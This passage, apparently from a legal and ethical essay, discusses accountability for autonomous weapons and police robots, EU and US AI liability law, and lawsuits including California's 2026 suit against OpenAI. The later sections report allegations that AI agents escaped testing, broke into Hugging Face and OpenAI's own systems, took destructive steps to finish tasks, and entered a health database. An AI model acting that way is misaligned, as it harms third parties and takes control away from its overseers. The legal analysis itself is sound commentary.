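Other philosophers have tried to close the gap without requiring this much control. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes John Danaher's suggestion that officers who order the use of robots could be strictly liable for any improper harm that follows. That would give them a reason to use robots cautiously. But strict liability is harsher for an officer than for a manufacturer, because the officer could be punished for a death he neither intended nor could have foreseen. A milder rule would hold officers liable only if they were reckless to deploy a weapon whose behavior nobody could predict. This would close much of the gap if lawmakers accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime.

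The Gradient essay defends punishing robots. It argues that a robot has to learn from human criticism to be useful in war, and that it could do so through "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong and its seriousness and changes the robot's later choices. The essay also cites an experiment in which people searched a room for objects while a robot called Robovie kept score. Everyone found at least the seven objects needed to win, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% held the robot at least partly accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable.

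In his slides, Asaro gives retribution, reform and deterrence as the purposes of punishment. Machine guilt could serve reform. Retribution is harder to make sense of, since the essay's robots feel no pain, and annoyance over a game is weak evidence that punishing a robot would satisfy a bereaved family. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch examine whether criminal law could hold an AI system directly liable, as it already does companies, when no human offender can be identified. They acknowledge the conventional objection that a machine lacks a guilty mind.

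### Why a more accurate weapon would not satisfy him

Asaro would still object to autonomous weapons even if lawmakers closed the accountability gap. In a 2012 paper, he argues that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to machines. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro counts a system as autonomous if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. The Predator drones of the time did not qualify, because people chose the targets and decided when to fire.

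The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harm to civilians that is out of proportion to the military gain. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack these laws prohibit. Asaro replies that these laws, unlike the rules of chess, require someone to interpret what people are doing. Under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. To count as direct participation, an act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. A farmer who fires a rifle at approaching soldiers might meet all three conditions, or he might be defending his family from looters in uniform.

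This part of the argument is dated, because Asaro assumed that autonomous systems would have a very limited ability to learn. His other argument does not depend on what machines can do. He understands due process as the right to question a rule, and its use in a particular case, before a human who can understand the objection. In his view, a killing that no person has considered is arbitrary, even if the target was lawful. Commanders may pass their authority to another responsible human, whom they must then supervise, but a machine cannot take on that responsibility. If software became better than any soldier at recognizing civilians, Asaro would have it advise soldiers and leave the decision to them.

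That compromise works well when the soldier has time and the advice improves his decisions. But if a machine acting alone wrongly killed two civilians in every hundred attacks, and soldiers who sometimes overruled it killed four, following Asaro's principle would lead to two more civilian deaths per hundred attacks. He accepts this in general terms, writing that no level of performance would justify replacing human judgment. Readers who think the laws of war exist mainly to save civilians will find his position hard to accept.

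In 2012, the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that autonomous weapons were inevitable and would arrive gradually, and that the precision of some systems might spare civilians. They therefore considered a ban unworkable and ethically questionable, and preferred to develop norms from existing law. Asaro answers that inventing a weapon does not make its adoption inevitable. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate either weapon, but they made both harder to sell at a profit or use without consequences. If weapons become autonomous through small steps that each seem acceptable, he sees that as a reason to set limits early.

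One weakness of the comparison with landmines is that inspectors can recognize a landmine, but the same drone may be autonomous or remotely controlled depending on its software. Asaro himself describes his proposal as new to arms control because it concerns how people decide to use a weapon rather than the weapon.

Asaro also appeals to human dignity, as does Human Rights Watch, which objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons violate dignity too.

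### Police robots

Police officers have to meet a stricter standard than soldiers, which Asaro's slides describe as preventing an imminent threat of death or grave bodily harm. A robot applying this standard would need a model of the physical world to see whether a man with a hammer is close enough to kill someone, and a model of the man's mind to judge whether he means to attack or is repairing a fence. In a 2016 Legal Talk Network podcast, a speaker whom the transcript identifies as Edward Obayashi, a sheriff's deputy and legal adviser, adds that even a visible gun does not prove a threat where open carry is legal.

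According to the slides, most police shootings involve an officer's self-defense, but that justification also fails for a robot, which has no life to defend. Asaro said on the podcast that someone who attacks a robot threatens only property. The officer controlling it from a distance is not in danger either, so only a threat to other people could justify killing. Even then, a robot might be able to stop the threat without killing anyone, because it can take risks in approaching a suspect that no officer would.

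In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) calls designing a robot that may use lethal force the "deadly design problem". Engineers might teach it to recognize raised hands, but much of the other legal guidance is more subtle. In a talk from the same year, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro raises the problem of people who need special consideration, such as those who are mentally ill, or those who are deaf and may not obey a spoken order because they didn't hear it. He also worries that police would send robots mainly to neighborhoods with many past arrests. The robots would then produce more arrests there, and the new data would seem to justify sending even more robots.

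Asaro concludes in his slides that there should be no autonomous use of force in policing. In the paper, he asks researchers for a moratorium on designing "any robotic systems" that use violent and lethal force against people. That wording could also cover remotely controlled robots, which makes it harder to defend. Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, points out that officers who fear for their lives may panic and shoot needlessly, while an officer in a control room has no such fear. Asaro made a similar point about soldiers in 2012, arguing that remote control could reduce mistakes made under stress without automating the decision to kill.

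### The Dallas robot

In July 2016 Micah Xavier Johnson shot twelve police officers in Dallas, killing five. He then hid in a parking garage and told negotiators he would kill more. After talks failed, police attached a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to him by remote control and detonated it. News reports described this as apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill.

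Responsibility was easy to trace. The police chief approved the plan, officers carried it out, and a person controlled the robot throughout. Scherer argues that the legal position was the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb himself. Calo, quoted by PoliceOne (2016), saw little difference from the use of a police sniper and said that no court would find a legal problem. If software had determined when to detonate the bomb, a court would have had to ask who was responsible for its assessment that Johnson was still a threat.

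Asaro questioned whether the force was necessary, which clear responsibility does not settle. In Stanford CIS's *Using remote-controlled robot to kill suspect may be a first*, he asked why the robot could not have carried tear gas. He also feared that armed robots would become standard equipment and that police would use them in less clear cases. *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, which Stanley (2016) wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union, raises the same concern about overuse.

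Even remote-controlled robots later proved controversial in San Francisco. The city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use them for lethal force in emergencies, according to CNAS's *How ‘Killer Robots’ Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes* (2023). After a public outcry, the board voted unanimously for a ban a week later.

Obayashi predicted on the podcast that police would never let a robot use force without human control, because victims can sue the police but not the military. If he is right, liability already gives police departments, but not armies, a reason to keep people in control.

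### The 2026 Geneva decision

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons. Midway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding agreement. But the convention requires consensus, and the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept binding limits. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections.

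On November 21 the parties settled for two years of work on an "international instrument", due to continue until 2028. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the text uses "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the parties left it to the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

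Thoni expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may use under restrictions. The line between the two is still disputed. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. On December 3 its law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

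A ban limited to weapons that target people might attract more support than a general one, because it would leave states free to use automatic defenses against incoming missiles. Asaro was also willing to discuss exemptions for missile defense. But such a ban could still permit an autonomous missile that targets tanks, even though its attacks would kill the crews. Asaro's 2012 principle would prohibit that missile unless a person had considered those lives and decided on the attack.

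## What lawmakers and courts have decided since 2017

The states in Geneva have until 2028 to write rules for weapons, but lawmakers and courts have already made decisions about civilian machines. The earliest and most radical proposal came on February 16, 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider six ways of dealing with damage by robots. Five of them concerned insurance, compensation funds and registration. The sixth would have made the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", liable for any damage they caused.

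In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose legal personhood for robots. They thought Parliament had overestimated what existing robots can do and had only a superficial understanding of their unpredictability. They also argued that no existing model of legal personhood fits a robot. Under the model used for humans, a robot would acquire human rights. The model used for companies doesn't fit either, because it relies on humans to represent and direct the company.

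The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 Parliament declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. Parliament asked instead for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission did not adopt that either. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive. Both left people and companies liable for harm, but only the Product Liability Directive became law.

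### Europe's new product liability law

The AI Liability Directive would have kept negligence as the basis for a claim but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's negligence had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

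The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces one from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9 to December 8. Without the correction, neither law would have covered a robot that first went on sale on December 9. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so no court has yet applied the new ones.

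The manufacturer of a defective product has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. Anyone who develops a product counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells it under its own brand. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A shop that cannot name a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked becomes liable. These rules partly address Asaro's worry that a victim may find nobody to sue.

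The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text prepared for signature that September, expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the law, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the content of an e-book cannot give rise to a claim.

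Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is less than full strict liability. If the delivery robots still cause five accidents a year with the safeguard installed, the victims recover only if the robots were defective. The directive also doesn't require insurance. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, member states may compensate the victim from a special fund, but they don't have to.

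Asaro was most concerned about systems that keep learning after release. In the European Union, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable" for the harm this behavior causes. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The maker of the household shopping agent that learned to buy a dangerous chemical therefore could not avoid liability by proving that the agent was harmless when sold.

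A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer controlled it. The shopping agent's maker would say that nobody could have discovered that the agent would start buying this chemical. The poisoned guest would answer that the defect was an agent that could learn to buy anything with no filter to stop it, and that engineers had known about this risk for years. This is the earlier disagreement over how broadly to describe a harm, but here the rules favor the victim, because the maker has to prove its case and the test is what anyone in the field could have discovered, not what the company knew. Member states may remove this defense, within limits.

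Victims ordinarily have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be hopeless for a learning system without the maker's records, so the European Union directive lets a claimant with a plausible case demand the relevant evidence. A court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to hand over the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the recitals, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

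The largest group left out is people who lose only money. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use for work. It allows claims for lost wages after an injury, but not for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any of these harms. If the shopping agent poisons a guest, the guest has a claim, but if it spends all the money in its owner's bank account on worthless goods, the owner has none under this law. Companies cannot claim under it for any of their own losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan terms that leave customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. A person in that position has to rely on contract or national negligence law, where the withdrawn directive would have helped.

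### Small developers and open-source software

The directive deals fairly well with Asaro's worry about hobbyists and open-source developers, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such a program into its robot and the program causes an accident, the manufacturer pays rather than the volunteer who wrote it. A developer who charges for the software, or takes users' personal data in exchange, generally loses the exemption.

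Small software companies get a weaker form of protection. Companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, but the one that pays can normally recover part of the sum from the others. A robot manufacturer may agree by contract not to recover anything from a small company that supplied a defective component. No contract can reduce what either company owes the victim, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's business terms would not limit an injured person's claim.

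The directive also gives manufacturers less reason to lock down their products than Asaro expected. Someone who substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control and sells it legally becomes its manufacturer and is liable for the parts the change affected. But people injured directly by a free program that nobody sold have no claim under the directive, and the volunteer who wrote the program may not have the money to pay a claim under other law.

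### The renewed argument in Brussels

The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face after the break-in there in July 2026, even if its rules had already applied. It compensates only natural persons, and it does not make a manufacturer liable for a product that the manufacturer has neither placed on the market nor put into service. OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

Risto Uuk told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament think the law does not fully protect the public or European businesses when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Uuk heads European policy at FLI, which funded Asaro's project. In a debate that October, Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. According to Stanciuc, Arba Kokalari,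 a center-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act works mainly through duties and fines, and fines do not compensate victims.

### California's AB 316

American lawmakers have done less, and mostly at the state level. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, addresses half of the problem Asaro identified, that machines can act without being legal agents. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

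AB 316 does not make anyone liable, however. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other recognized wrong. Defendants may dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and point to the fault of other people, including the plaintiff. The maker of the shopping agent could no longer argue in a California court that the agent had made its own decision, the excuse that Ayres and Balkin thought the law should never accept. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the purchase, and if the jury agreed, a negligence claim would fail.

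The excuse may also never have helped defendants much. A court cannot assign a share of the damages to a program, so a defendant who blamed one would usually have been arguing, in effect, about causation or foreseeability. The main benefit of AB 316 may be that it stops the excuse from confusing juries.

### Two cases in Florida

The largest verdict so far concerns a car that shared control with its driver. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. While he was reaching down for a phone he had dropped, the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

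On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its own share, about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed McGee alone and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

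*Benavides* is weak evidence about Asaro's problem because the car had a human driver and the foreseeable danger was his inattention, so nobody had to explain strange behavior by a learning system. The case shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a careless user is also at fault, contrary to what Asaro's hammer example suggested. It also shows that a victim can lose compensation when each party pays only its share. McGee's share of the compensation was about $86 million, and few drivers could pay even a small fraction of that.

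A second Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, raised the question of whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued the makers of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando let her product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

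The judge's distinction resembles the European one between software and information, and both are hard to apply to a chatbot. A dangerous answer is content and also the output of a design, so lawyers will describe it in whichever way helps their client. More rulings may follow. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to its users by November 2026.

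Members of Congress have proposed opposite ways to settle the question nationally. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June of that year, would protect developers from some suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. Neither bill had passed the Senate by the end of 2025.

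### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case is the closest any court has come to Asaro's scenario, because the agents attacked a third party without any human telling them to. In August, OpenAI acknowledged the break-in and said the models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which contradicts CSIS's statement that the models touched no customer data.

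The rest is allegation, and no court has yet ruled on it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses its two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missing or ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misleading the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

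California makes one claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It makes another for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. In the announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is also the main objection to a purely permissive policy.

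In the complaint, the California Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General also alleges that these models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are consistent if foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, because OpenAI would not then have needed to predict that the agents would choose Hugging Face. On the state's account, the company knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and often took destructive steps to finish a task, and their unpredictability was a reason to contain them better. If a court accepts this reasoning, a developer that knew its system was dangerously unpredictable could not use that unpredictability as an excuse.

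The argument is strong if the state can prove that the warning signs existed. It would be weaker against a developer whose system had no history of problems.

The second half of Asaro's diagnosis hardly applies here. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and controlled the environment, so there was no user or separate deployer to share the blame. A spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to stronger safeguards. It has not publicly argued that the agents acted on their own. Other labs may have the same problem, but that is a poor defense to the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

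California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (also reported in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian who relied on a misleading statement about safety, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

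Campaign groups had already brought a similar case. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI, which somewhat weakens the objection about being singled out. It alleges that AI agents acting without human control entered an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. The groups may have trouble showing they are entitled to sue, because that law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves.

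Hugging Face is not a party to either suit, and civil penalties go to the government, so the company would probably have to bring its own claim, most likely for negligence, to recover what the intrusion cost. AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, but OpenAI could still argue that it had no reason to foresee such an attack.
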